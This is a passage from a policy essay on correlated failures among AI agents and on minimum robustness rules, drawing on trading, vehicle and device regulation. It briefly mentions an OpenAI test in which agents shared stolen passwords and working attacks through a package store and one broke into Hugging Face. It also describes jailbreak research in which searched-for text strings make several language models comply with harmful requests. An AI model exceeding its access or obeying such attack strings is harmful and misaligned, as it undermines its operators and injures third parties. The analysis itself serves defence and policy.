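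Six of the programs never failed, and the others were right more than 99% of the time. But in 1,255 of the test cases, two or more programs failed together, about ten times as many as expected if the failures were independent. In two cases, eight failed at once. The students had not copied one another's mistakes, but some parts of the problem were harder than others, and people who work separately tend to make mistakes on the same hard parts.

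Language models have more in common than those students did, because developers train them on much of the same text with similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four choices, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes. But the larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when their companies and architectures differed.

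This counts against the hope that competition between developers will supply the variety. Models have improved greatly since that study and make fewer mistakes, but if the trend has continued, the mistakes that remain are more likely to be shared across models.

How much a shared weakness matters depends on how many designs fail together. Suppose that one fifth of each design's 5% risk comes from something all ten designs share, such as training data or a component like PHP, and the rest is independent. Compared with fully independent risks, the chance that three or more designs fail together rises only from 1.2% to 1.6%. The chance that five or more fail together rises more than a hundredfold, from 0.006% to 1%, and almost all of that 1% comes from the shared cause.

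The same issue arises when one agent checks another's work. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, proposes "engineered heterogeneity", meaning that the process that proposes an action should not be the only one to approve and audit it. Variety helps most here because harm gets through only if every check fails, as with Varian's walls one behind another. If an agent proposes a harmful action 5% of the time, and an independent checker misses 5% of those, harmful actions get through only 0.25% of the time. If the checker is a copy of the same model, it may accept nearly all of them, since whatever misled the first copy will probably mislead the second. The findings of Kim and colleagues suggest that a checker from another company would do better than a copy, but would still let through more than 0.25%.

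### Counting the attacks that break a group of models

Errors on exam questions are only a rough guide to what an attacker can do. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, propose a more direct measure. Security tests usually report how often attacks break each model separately, or how often an attack on one model also works on others. A real attacker can prepare a handful of different attacks and try them all. *Systemic adversarial robustness* measures how many that attacker needs:

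$$\text{SAR} = \frac{\text{fewest distinct attacks that together break a given share of the models}}{\text{number of models}}.$$

If one attack breaks all eight models, the value is 1/8. If breaking each model takes a different attack, the value is 1. A low value means the models share weaknesses, even if each is hard to break.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first tried the measure on small programs that recognise handwritten digits. Groups whose members differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training scored lowest. Groups that combined different kinds of network scored much higher, so varying the design did make the programs' weaknesses more varied, at least on this simple task.

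They then studied how *distillation* affects a group of language models. In distillation, developers train one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one, to pass on some of its abilities. The experiment used eight open models from five developers. The attacks were short strings of text added to harmful requests to make the models comply. A search program looked for a string that worked on as many models as possible, set those models aside, and searched again for a string that worked on the rest.

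The researchers ran this search on the original models, again after training all eight on outputs of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, and once more after further training on outputs of Anthropic's Claude Opus. Averaged over 100 harmful requests, these are the numbers of attacks it took:

| Models to break, out of eight | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1 outputs | After Claude outputs too |
|---|---|---|---|
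| 4 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 5.4 | 4.1 | 3.8 |

The top row may be the most worrying for a shared environment. Even before the extra training, two attacks on average were enough to break half of the models, although the models came from five developers. If harm occurs once half of the agents are compromised, eight models with these weaknesses give little more protection than two or three would.

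A group of models can lose variety without its individual models becoming much weaker. The researchers trained ten smaller models on DeepSeek-R1's outputs and tracked the attacks needed to break 85% of the group. That measure fell by 15.0%, while the models' average individual robustness fell by only 5.3%. The group measure also dropped clearly after a twentieth of one pass through the training data, while individual robustness took about three times as long to do so. A developer who tested only its own model would have seen a small decline, but not that the model now shared more weaknesses with its competitors' models.

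The exact figures call for caution because the models are small and open, and the search program had full access to them, which an attacker on a commercial service would not have. A smaller test with attacks that used only the models' replies found a result in the same direction. The figures are also upper limits, because a better search might find fewer attacks that achieve the same result. The researchers prove that setting models aside one batch at a time can give up to three times the true number for a group of eight, even with a perfect search at each step. Some of the fall from 5.4 to 3.8 could therefore be due to the search working better on the trained models.

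The experiment also doesn't show that the shared teacher caused the whole decline. The researchers compared the same models before and after training, and any further training can weaken models' refusals, which makes them easier to break together. It would help to add a group in which each model learned from a different teacher. If that group's score fell as far, the extra training would be the cause, and developers could not avoid the decline by choosing different teachers.

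A model that gives a harmful answer in a test won't necessarily take a harmful action as an agent with permissions, tools and a monitor. Still, buyers can't assume that models from different companies have different weaknesses.

### What variety costs

Testing and repairing ten designs takes more work than one, so if the total effort stays the same, each design gets less of it. If this raises each design's chance of a serious flaw from 5% to 9%, the chance that three or more of the ten are flawed is 5.4%, slightly worse than the 5% for a single well-tested design.

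Even a single widely used design can be poorly maintained. PHP runs seven-tenths of the web, yet Whittaker describes its foundation as badly short of money, with more bug reports arriving and about the same number of contributors to deal with them. If the sites that use PHP can't pay for the proper upkeep of one language, it's hard to believe they would pay for the upkeep of ten.

AI may reduce this cost, since it can write and test software much more cheaply than people can. But if the same model writes all ten versions, they will probably share some mistakes, as the versions by Knight and Leveson's students did. Cheaper bug-finding also helps attackers. Variety protects partly because an attacker has to study each design separately, which is less of an obstacle once a program can study them all overnight.

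Agents of different designs may also have more trouble working together, as happened with Hammond and colleagues' two models, which had learned opposite rules for making way for an emergency vehicle. Small differences between machines that should be identical can be just as dangerous, as with Knight Capital's one outdated server. Computers need common rules to share a network, as vehicles do to share a road, and some of those rules will make them more alike.

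Some kinds of variety add very little work. In 2006, Microsoft announced that it would scramble the code of Windows Vista to make it harder for worms to spread, eWeek reports. The technique puts parts of a program at different memory addresses on different computers, while leaving Microsoft with only one system to test and repair. An attack that relies on one address will usually crash the program instead of taking it over. If there are 256 possible positions, an attack that guesses one of them works on about one computer in 256.

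Giving every camera its own random password works the same way. But scrambled addresses don't stop an attacker who has the password, and a unique password doesn't stop one who can get in without it. It isn't clear what the equivalent would be for language models. Different instructions can make copies of a model trade differently, but an attack on a weakness in the model itself may work whatever its instructions are.

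### Dividing agents without redesigning them

Compartmentalisation needs no new designs. Vivek and colleagues proposed it for a city's connected cars, which they would divide among twenty separate networks. Compartmentalisation also partly explains what Schneier observed about the Storm worm, since many vulnerable computers were inside networks that the worm couldn't enter.

OpenAI's test shows the difference between separating agents and varying their models. If each agent had had its own package store, the agents could not have used it to share stolen passwords and working attacks, even though nearly all of them would still have run on the same model. One agent might still have broken into Hugging Face, but the other 700 or so would have had to find their own way in. Different models with a shared message board might have caused more harm, because each could have contributed the attacks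 it was best at.

Dividing agents into compartments gives defenders time to respond, even when an attacker can use the same flaw in every compartment. Suppose a company divides its agents among ten networks, an intruder needs a day to enter each one, and the company can repair them all in three days. The intruder reaches only three networks. A single design helps here, because one repair works everywhere. But the division helps only if it actually slows the attacker. Websites that run PHP sit on thousands of separate networks, yet attackers still made millions of attempts within a day, because every public website accepts requests from anyone.

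An accident can also affect every compartment if the same event reaches all of them. Independent control centres could have limited the effects of a server failure in Wuhan, but they would have helped much less during the San Francisco blackout, when cars all over the affected area sent requests for help at dark traffic lights. Five centres would each have had a fifth of the staff and a fifth of the requests, so the workload per person would have been the same. A car from a company with a different rule for dark lights might have driven on, so a mix of rules might have helped, as might a better rule for all the cars.

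It is usually easier to start with separate networks, because their owner can set them up without waiting for someone to build another model. The number of networks matters less than what they still share, such as an update server, a login system or a supplier of remote assistance. A faulty update, or anyone who takes over the update server, can reach every network at once.

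## Minimum requirements already in force for traders, vehicles and connected devices

Using varied agents or dividing them into groups can limit how many fail together, but neither improves the worst agent. A *minimum robustness requirement* addresses the worst agent directly by barring any agent from an environment unless it passes a stated standard. Several laws already set similar requirements for brokers, cars and household devices.

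Some of these laws set standards for the product, such as rules for a camera's password. Others cover the operator's procedures, such as how a broker checks its orders. Trading halts are instead an *environment-side limit*, a safeguard in the market that works whatever the traders' programs do.

| Rule | What it regulates | Who checks before use | Systems already in use | Status in December 2026 |
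|---|---|---|---|---|
| US market access rule | Broker's procedures | The broker | Covered | In force since July 2011 |
| EU algorithmic trading standards | Trading firm's procedures | The firm | Covered | In force since January 2018 |
| US price bands | The market | Nobody needs to | Covered | In force since April 2013 |
| UN Regulation 155, in the EU | Carmaker's procedures and the car | A public authority | Exempt | In force for all new cars since July 2024 |
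| California's SB 327 | The device | The maker | Exempt | In force since January 2020 |
| UK product security regime | The device | The maker | Exempt | In force since April 2024 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | The product and the maker's procedures | Usually the maker | Reporting duties only | Reporting since September 2026, the rest from December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk AI systems | Usually the maker | Mostly exempt | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |

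### Orders that a broker must block

Before 2010, a broker could let a customer's program send orders to an exchange under the broker's name without checking them first. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) cites an estimate that this "naked" access accounted for 38% of daily trading in American shares. The SEC calculated that a single faulty program sending 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, would place 120,000 orders worth $720 million if the fault went unnoticed for two minutes. In a smaller incident in September 2008, mistaken orders from one firm reportedly cut Google's share price by as much as 93%.

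The SEC adopted the market access rule in November 2010. It applies to every broker with direct access to an exchange and covers customers' orders as well as the broker's own. The broker must have automatic controls that block an order before it reaches the exchange if the order would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or looks like a mistake. With few exceptions, the broker can't hand these controls over to others. It must review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. The rule doesn't exempt old software. Brokers had to comply from 14 July 2011, although the SEC extended the deadline for some requirements in a June 2011 notice.

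The rule had been in force for a year when Knight Capital's old code started trading. The code sent about 1,500 orders a second, calculated from figures in SEC (2013), which was worse than the fault the SEC had imagined. In its annual review, Knight had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It had not considered what would happen if the order router malfunctioned. In the certificate for 2012, the chief executive did not state that the controls complied with the rule. Knight paid a $12 million penalty, the first under the rule, without admitting or denying the findings.

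That penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost. A fine of this size gives a firm little extra reason to be careful if its errors mainly hurt the firm itself. It would matter more for a firm whose errors mostly cost other people money.

Brokers also have much freedom to decide what counts as a reasonable control. This weakens one advantage Varian saw in a fixed standard of care, which is that everyone aims at the same level. FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations* reports a recent $85,000 fine. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures*, which appears to cover the same settlement, reports that the broker's control for shares above $50 allowed prices up to 5% away from the reference price, while the exchange's guideline for an obvious error was 3%. The broker gave no reason for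 the difference.

Such failings are still common enough that FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, warns about them. Its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) lists limits that don't suit a firm's business, order types left out of firms' checks, and annual reviews with no written record. The report doesn't give the number of firms with these failings, so it can't show whether compliance is improving. No study appears to isolate the rule's effect on the frequency or cost of trading errors.

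### Europe's standards for trading programs

The EU's MiFID II law, which has applied since January 2018, regulates firms that use *algorithmic trading*, in which a computer automatically decides details of an order such as its price or timing. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026) explains that the definition excludes a program that only chooses which exchange to send an order to. The definition would cover a language model that decides what to buy and when.

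The detailed standards require a firm to test its programs before using them, have controls that stop mistaken orders, and be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once. The firm assesses itself every year. National regulators supervise the firms but don't approve each program in advance.

Such controls limited the Nordic flash crash of 2 May 2022 but didn't prevent it. A trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion by mistake. The bank's controls blocked part of the order, and a trading program sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest. Although the controls and the trader together stopped more than 99% of the order, the sales were enough to make share prices plunge briefly in several countries. British regulators, who enforce similar rules, later fined Citigroup £61.6 million.

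European regulators reviewed firms' controls in 2024 in response to that crash, according to Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*. In February 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA, 2026) published guidance on areas where national regulators had been supervising firms differently, including testing and pre-trade controls. Firms with equally good programs may therefore have faced different demands in different countries under the same law. The guidance isn't binding, according to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*.

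Linklaters reports a warning, especially relevant to AI, that many small changes to a program can add up to a large, untested change in its behaviour. A firm that updates its trading model every week could pass its yearly assessment with a program quite different from the one it originally tested.

As with the American rule, no study seems to separate the effect of these standards from that of other changes in European markets since 2018.

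### Price bands and trading pauses

A month after the flash crash of May 2010, American exchanges introduced trading pauses for individual shares, which took effect only after a share had traded at an extreme price. The *limit up-limit down* system, which replaced these pauses from April 2013, prevents trades at extreme prices. The SEC approved it as a trial in May 2012 and made it permanent on 11 April 2019.

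A central computer calculates each share's average price over the previous five minutes and sets a band around it. According to the LULD Plan's website, the band is 5% either side for large companies' shares above $3, and 10% for most others. If a large company's shares have averaged $25, nobody can trade them below $23.75 or above $26.25. If the best available price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. These bands would have prevented Accenture's shares from falling to one cent in 2010.

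Share prices reached the edge of their bands 97,195 times in 2025, according to the LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), but only 10,763 of these cases led to a pause. In the other 89%, trading returned to normal within 15 seconds. Pauses were 22% more frequent than in 2024, but this increase is a poor measure of how well the system works, since a volatile year produces more pauses.

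The effects of trading halts are better evidenced than those of any of the other rules. *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Extraordinary Transitory Volatility* (Hughes, Ritter and Zhang, 2017), an SEC staff study, found that large, short-lived price swings were rarer under the bands than when American shares had no such limits. It also found some evidence that the bands worked better than the simple pauses of 2010. But *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events* (Moise and Flaherty, 2017), by other SEC economists, used cancelled trades as a rough measure of obvious errors and found no fewer of them under the bands than under the simple pauses. Having some limit may be much better than having none, and refining it may add less. Both studies compare different periods, however, and one period can be calmer than another for reasons unrelated to the rules.

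Kasahara and Yamada (2026), in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, studied the Tokyo Stock Exchange, where trading in a share pauses after its price moves by a fixed number of yen. If the trigger is 30 yen for all shares between 1,000 and 1,500 yen, a share at 1,000 yen has to move 3% before trading stops, and one at 1,500 yen only 2%. This difference is unrelated to news about either company, so it allows a fairer comparison between shares that pause and shares that don't. They found that pauses reduced volatility afterwards and narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices.

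Trading pauses can also do harm. On the morning of 24 August 2015, American exchanges declared nearly 1,300 pauses, compared with an average of 43 a day in 2025. Many affected funds that trade like shares, and with so many prices frozen, traders struggled to work out what the funds were worth. Part of the trouble was the starting price used to calculate the day's first price bands. Hughes's *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan* found that the number of pauses fell by more than 75% after the exchanges changed how they set this price for shares that hadn't traded in the opening auction. Most of the earlier pauses were therefore probably unnecessary. A badly set limit in a shared environment affects everyone, including traders whose own programs are sound.

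The bands apply only from 9.30 a.m. to 4 p.m. Because some exchanges plan to trade almost around the clock, the SEC approved separate overnight bands in August 2026, due to start on 6 December. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) describes bands of 20%, with no automatic pauses, from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. A share that closed at $25 and was still at that price in the evening could trade between $20 and $30 overnight. Neither set of bands covers the early morning or the evening, partly so that prices can adjust when companies publish their results.

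### Approval before a car goes on sale

UN Regulation 155 is stricter than the trading rules in that a carmaker needs a public authority's approval before it can sell a car. In the EU, the regulation has applied to new types of vehicle since July 2022 and to every new car since 7 July 2024 (Fortune, 2024), though some news reports give the date as 1 July.

A carmaker must have a management system for preventing and handling hacking throughout a vehicle's life, according to BusinessLIVE's *Cybersecurity laws kill some petrol Porsche models in EU* (2024). Every new car also needs a certificate that it has protection against 70 listed vulnerabilities, according to Autocar's *Cybersecurity regulations*. Dealers can no longer register new cars of an old design that fails the standard, so a promise to improve the next model isn't enough.

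Several carmakers stopped selling such designs in Europe. News reports named nine models, and S&P Global confirmed that the rule was the reason for five: the Porsche Boxster, 718 Cayman and Macan and the Audi R8 and TT. The true number may be higher, because DW reported that Volkswagen blamed the cost of complying for the end of its Up small car and Transporter T6.1 van. Volkswagen's head of brand said the company would have had to install a completely new electronic architecture.

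S&P Global estimates that updating an existing model can easily cost more than $1 million. Spread over another 20,000 sales, $1 million would add only $50 per car, too little to justify dropping a popular model. Either the real cost was many times higher, as Volkswagen's explanation suggests, or the companies would soon have dropped these models anyway, and probably both are true. CAR magazine's *Cybersecurity and car thefts* (2024) notes that the Macan, the electric Up and the Renault Zoe were all more than ten years old. A fixed cost per model also falls most heavily on designs that sell in small numbers, so a minimum standard can reduce the variety of cars on the road.

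Porsche kept selling its older models in countries with looser rules. Cars already on European roads can stay there. If a country replaces 5% of its cars each year, about 12% of its cars have come under the full rule since July 2024. Many of the rest are too old to have an internet connection, but connected cars sold in the years just before the rule may remain in use for another decade or more.

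Nobody is known to have disabled cars across a city by hacking them, either before Regulation 155 or since, so incident counts can't yet show whether the regulation works against this threat, the one that matters most here. No published study seems to isolate its effect on smaller attacks such as thefts. The regulation also concerns attacks rather than accidents, so a robotaxi could comply and still stop on a ring road when its company's servers fail.

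In the United States, carmakers certify their own cars, and no federal safety standard covers cybersecurity. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration published recommended practices in 2022, but they are voluntary. The agency can act once a safety defect appears. In 2015, after two researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet, Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Unlike Europe's ban on new registrations, a recall reaches cars that people already own. But it usually comes only after somebody has found the flaw, and an attacker may find it first.

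### From password bans to the Cyber Resilience Act

California passed the first of the device laws, SB 327, two years after Mirai. Governor Jerry Brown signed it on 28 September 2018, and makers had to comply from 1 January 2020, according to Hunton. The law requires them to give each connected device "reasonable" security. According to the text in Justia's *2018 California Code* (2018), a device that people can log in to from outside the home network meets this standard if each unit has a different factory password or if the owner must set a new one before first use. Either measure would have stopped the original Mirai, but not the later version that attacked routers.

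Nobody checks the device before it goes on sale, and the law doesn't require online stores to check either. Only government lawyers such as the state attorney general can enforce the law, as Morrison Foerster's *New California IoT Law Requires Security for Connected Devices* explains. So if thousands of Californian cameras knock a website offline, its owner can't use this law to sue the cameras' maker. The law also names no specific penalties, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California passes new connected device cybersecurity law*. No enforcement case appears to be publicly known.

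The British regime, in force since 29 April 2024, has clearer duties and larger penalties. It bans shared factory passwords and easily guessed ones. Makers must also tell people how to report a security flaw and how long the product will receive security updates. They sign a statement that the product complies, but no outside body has to test it, according to InterTradeIreland's *Understanding the UK Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act*. Importers and retailers have duties too. The Office for Product Safety and Standards can order a company to stop selling or recall a product, and fines can reach £10 million or 4% of global revenue, whichever is higher, as IoT M2M Council's *UK PSTI tightens IoT cyber regulation* reports.

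Only these three of the 13 measures experts recommended became law, according to ITPro's *Everything you need to know about the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act*. The consumer group Which? wanted the law to cover online marketplaces and to set a minimum period for updates. The law requires a maker to state how long it will provide updates, but the maker can choose a very short period.

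Before the rules took effect, the British government's technology department, DSIT, commissioned a survey of device makers to measure compliance. DSIT's *Cyber Security of Consumer IoT* summarises the survey. According to the full survey report, the researchers had trouble reaching companies by phone, so they added a second round of desk research. A survey like this can serve as a baseline, but showing the law's effect would require a second survey afterwards, and even that would measure whether makers comply rather than whether criminals infect fewer devices. Australia has since introduced similar rules, and *Cyber security standards for consumer smart devices* (Pascoe, Cheung and Tjeuw, 2026) reports that awareness of them among companies has been mixed.

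The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes much further. It covers almost any hardware or software that connects to a network. It became law on 10 December 2024, and its duties start in stages. From 11 December 2027, companies will have to design new products securely and normally provide security updates for at least five years. Most makers will assess their own products, but some riskier products will need an outside assessment.

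The reporting duties started on 11 September 2026. Until then, companies had mostly shared information about flaws voluntarily, as Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026) point out in *Get Ready*. Once a maker learns of someone exploiting a flaw in its product, it now has 24 hours to send a first warning and 72 hours to send a fuller report, according to itcko's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. As ScanDog's *What Changes in 2026 and 2027 under the Cyber Resilience Act?* explains, these duties also apply to products already on the market, whereas the design requirements will apply only to products put on the market from December 2027.

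The PHP flaws came to light less than six weeks after the reporting duties began. A company that sold a product in the EU containing a vulnerable copy of PHP would have had to send a warning within a day of learning that attackers were exploiting the flaw in that product. The reports go to the authorities, so outsiders can't easily tell how many companies sent one. Reporting could help other makers discover that they share a flaw, though it doesn't make any device more robust by itself.

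Attacks from hijacked devices have grown enormously since California's law took effect, but the law could have affected only a small share of the world's devices, so this growth doesn't show that it failed. Suppose a country with 10% of the world's connected cameras bans shared default passwords and replaces a fifth of those cameras each year. After two years, the ban would have secured only 4% of the world's cameras, far too few to end an outbreak like Mirai.

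The true effect could be larger if makers sell the same product everywhere. They are much more likely to do so with a random password, which costs very little, than with a car's new electronics. But no study seems to isolate any device law's effect. Researchers could compare infection rates among devices made just before and just after a ban, then make the same comparison in a country without a ban to account for other improvements.

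### Article 15 of the AI Act

None of these rules sets a standard for how well an AI model resists attack. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will set one for AI systems that the law classes as high-risk. Makers will have to design these systems to be accurate, secure and robust throughout their use. The systems will also have to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from interaction with people or other systems, and be protected against attacks such as tampering with training data or feeding a model inputs designed to mislead it.

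Article 15 doesn't apply yet, so there are no results to report. It was due to take effect for many high-risk systems in August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July postponed it, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The new date is 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that help choose job applicants or control the electricity supply. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts or medical devices, it is 2 August 2028.

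The list of high-risk uses leaves out ordinary share trading, and cars come under separate vehicle law. A general-purpose agent that does tasks online is covered only if its maker intends it for one of the listed uses. Most systems already on the market when the duties begin will also be exempt until their makers significantly change the design, which gives companies some reason to leave old systems unchanged.

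## Whether every deployed AI agent should have to meet a minimum of robustness

A business can connect a language model to its email, its bank account and the open internet without showing that the resulting agent resists attack. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will change this only for high-risk uses, and not before December 2027. A universal minimum would cover every agent in a shared environment. The best argument for it is that one owner's carelessness can make other owners' precautions a waste of money. The rule would be a weak guarantee of safety, because a few agents that escape it may be enough to cause the harm.

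### Proposals and work on standards

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) makes the most explicit proposal, in which AI agents trade services with one another in a controlled market. Before entering, an agent would have to show a minimum of robustness against hostile inputs and sudden changes in its surroundings. An agent that passed would get a certificate, but would be retested from time to time as the tests improved. Authorised people would also have to be able to stop the agent and any work it had handed to others.

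Part of their reasoning is economic. Safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so careful developers may lose customers to careless ones unless everyone must pass the same checks or buyers will pay more for a certified agent. But they name no test or pass mark. They also want the certificates to be "formally verifiable", and no formal proof is known of a large language model's resistance to prompt injection. Their rule would apply only inside the market, which they would keep apart from the open internet. The market's operator could enforce the rule by refusing entry, but an agent that already browses the web would never have to apply.

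The power to refuse entry to agents that fall below a minimum depends on who governs the environment. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish between agents that one organisation governs, agents whose owners share a set of rules, and agents in open environments with no central authority. A company can impose a minimum on its own agents, and a marketplace can write one into its terms. On the open internet, a single owner cannot apply most of the useful controls. Reid and colleagues make no policy recommendations, but they point to gaps that neither single organisations nor voluntary groups can close, and the argument for a legal minimum starts from those gaps.

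US work on standards for AI agents is at an early stage. In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was still asking the public how to measure and improve agent security, according to ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026). A month later it started an initiative on agent standards. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) says industry will lead these standards, with further work on open protocols, security and identity. On 9 November NIST (2026) published a draft vocabulary for attacks on agents and defences against them, open for comment until 18 December. NIST hopes a common language will help later standards, so an official minimum for robustness is probably some way off.

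European law comes closer to a minimum but divides the duties among many parties. One agent may combine a model, tools and a memory system from different companies, while the AI Act gives separate duties to providers, importers, distributors and the businesses that use a system. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 30 experts, argues that such duties don't map cleanly onto an agent's whole chain of work. Financial regulators have focused on suppliers instead. The EU's DORA regulation treats financial firms' technology suppliers as critical infrastructure, and *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) expects Britain to designate major AI providers as "critical third parties" under a similar regime by the end of the year.

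American state laws on frontier AI are narrower. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require large developers of the most capable models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Neither law imposes duties on a dentist who runs a booking agent on one of those models, or on someone who runs an agent on a small open model.

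### How one owner's protection depends on another's

In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland. Someone in Malta had checked in the bag containing the bomb. The bag reached the plane through Frankfurt and London, and neither airport inspected it. An airline that searched every bag its own passengers checked in could still have lost the aircraft. In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2003) use this problem to ask when a firm has good reason to pay for protection that other firms can undermine.

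Suppose that two owners each run one agent. An unprotected agent has a 20% chance of a breach that harms its own owner, and a 50% chance of harming its neighbour. A harmed owner loses 100, and a second breach adds nothing to the loss. Protection costs 15 and makes an agent safe for both owners, but it can't stop harm that arrives from an unprotected neighbour. If neither owner pays for it, each can expect to lose

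$$pL + (1-p)\,qL = 20 + 0.8\times 50 = 60 ,$$

where $p$ is the 20%, $q$ the 50% and $L$ the loss of 100. The factor 0.8 appears because harm from the neighbour matters only if the owner's own agent has not already caused the loss. One owner's expected cost in all four cases is:

| | Neighbour protects | Neighbour does not |
|---|---|---|
| Owner protects | 15 | 65 |
| Owner does not | 20 | 60 |

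An owner whose neighbour protects will spend 15 to avoid losing 20. If the neighbour does not protect, spending 15 only reduces the expected loss from 60 to 50, so it is not worth it. Both owners may therefore go unprotected, at a cost of 60 each instead of 15, only because each expects the other to do nothing.

A rule requiring both agents to protect themselves solves this problem. Each saves 45, and neither has a reason to break the rule as long as the other keeps it. A fine of slightly more than 5 on unprotected agents would also work, and nobody would have to pay it. Brookings' *Interdependent Security* concludes more generally that society usually can't leave this kind of security to the private market alone.

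The owners might manage without a law, though. If one protects first and can prove it, the other has good reason to follow. For larger groups, Heal and Kunreuther (2007), in *Modeling interdependent risks*, worked out the smallest coalition whose decision to protect would lead everyone else to do the same. Kunreuther and Heal also suggest that an airline association could require its members to search all bags and let them refuse bags from airlines that don't.

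Voluntary agreement becomes more fragile as the number of agents grows. If each of $k$ unprotected neighbours adds its own 50% chance of harm, an owner gains $20\times 0.5^k$ by protecting. With one unprotected neighbour the gain is 10, which is less than the cost of 15, and with ten it is 0.02. So if every agent can reach every other, one unprotected agent among a thousand is enough to make protection not worth its cost for the owners of the other 999. Kunreuther and Heal found the same tendency in computer networks, where the incentive to protect a machine approaches zero as the number of unprotected machines grows. The effect is weaker for airlines, because a bomb in a bag can destroy only one plane.

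### When strangers bear the loss

In the example so far, owners have borne all the losses. In practice, the owner of a hijacked camera or a stalled robotaxi often bears only a small part. Suppose that of every 100 lost, the owner bears 10 and strangers bear 90, with everything else as before.

| | Each owner's expected cost | Strangers' expected loss per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both protect | 15 | 0 |
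| Neither protects | 6 | 54 |

Protection now saves an owner at most 2 and still costs 15. If the two owners coordinated, they would agree to leave both agents unprotected, since each would be 9 better off. An industry association would have the same interest. Only somebody who represents the strangers can change the result. The fine has to rise from just over 5 to just over 14. Kunreuther and Heal recognised this as a separate reason for enforced rules, citing building codes, since a collapsed building also hurts people who don't own it.

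Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, go further, arguing that coordination isn't the problem even among the firms themselves. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System, but the views are their own and the paper is preliminary. In their model, a firm's best level of protection doesn't depend on what other firms do. Each firm guards against its own breaches and against trouble it spreads that later returns to it, but it gains nothing from sparing other firms trouble. They call the result "a pure Pigouvian externality, not a coordination failure", meaning that firms ignore harm that falls on others. Talks between firms won't help, because each is already doing what suits it best. The remedy is to cut the links between firms or to make a minimum level of protection compulsory.

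In a simulated network of 200 firms, the level of protection best for the whole group was on average more than three times the level firms chose. Imposing the group's best level cut expected harm by 39%. These figures only illustrate how the model works, because Nagaraj and Lee did not fit it to real firms.

The two models disagree mainly because they count losses differently. Kunreuther and Heal assume that a second breach does no further damage, so a careless neighbour can make protection pointless. Nagaraj and Lee add up the losses from each breach. If losses were added this way in the example, where owners bear all of them, protection would save an owner 20 whatever the neighbour did, so every owner would buy it for 15. Kunreuther and Heal's assumption suits a firm that one breach can bankrupt, while adding up losses suits a firm that suffers many smaller ones.

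The two sides are also closer than their dispute suggests. If protection costs 40 instead of 15 in Kunreuther and Heal's model, each owner's total cost is 40 when both protect and 60 when neither does. But each can save at least 20 by dropping out, whatever the other does. Kunreuther and Heal recognised this as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which everyone gains from an agreement but each can do better by breaking it, so a promise to protect is worthless unless there is a penalty for breaking it.

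Nagaraj and Lee's argument, however, supports different minimums for different firms, because the right level for each firm depends on how many others it can harm, directly or through intermediaries. They would set a much higher minimum for a firm at the centre of the network than for one at its edge.

### If 1% of agents escape the rule

Suppose that without any rule, each of 1,000 agents has a 10% chance of being exploitable, independently of the others, so about 100 of them are. A rule then makes every agent that complies completely safe, which is generous, but 1% of agents escape it. The ten that escape still have a 10% chance each, and the chance that at least one of them is exploitable is

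$$1-0.9^{10}\approx 65\% .$$

The rule reduces the average number of exploitable agents from 100 to one, but the chance of finding at least one is about 63%, as it was for 1,000 agents that each had a 0.1% chance of being exploitable. How much this matters again depends on the threshold.

| Exploitable agents needed for wide harm | No rule | 5% escape | 1% escape | 0.1% escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
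| 1 | practically certain | 99.5% | 65% | 10% |
| 2 | practically certain | 97% | 26% | nil |
| 5 | practically certain | 57% | 0.2% | nil |
| 10 | practically certain | 2.5% | 1 in 10 billion | nil |

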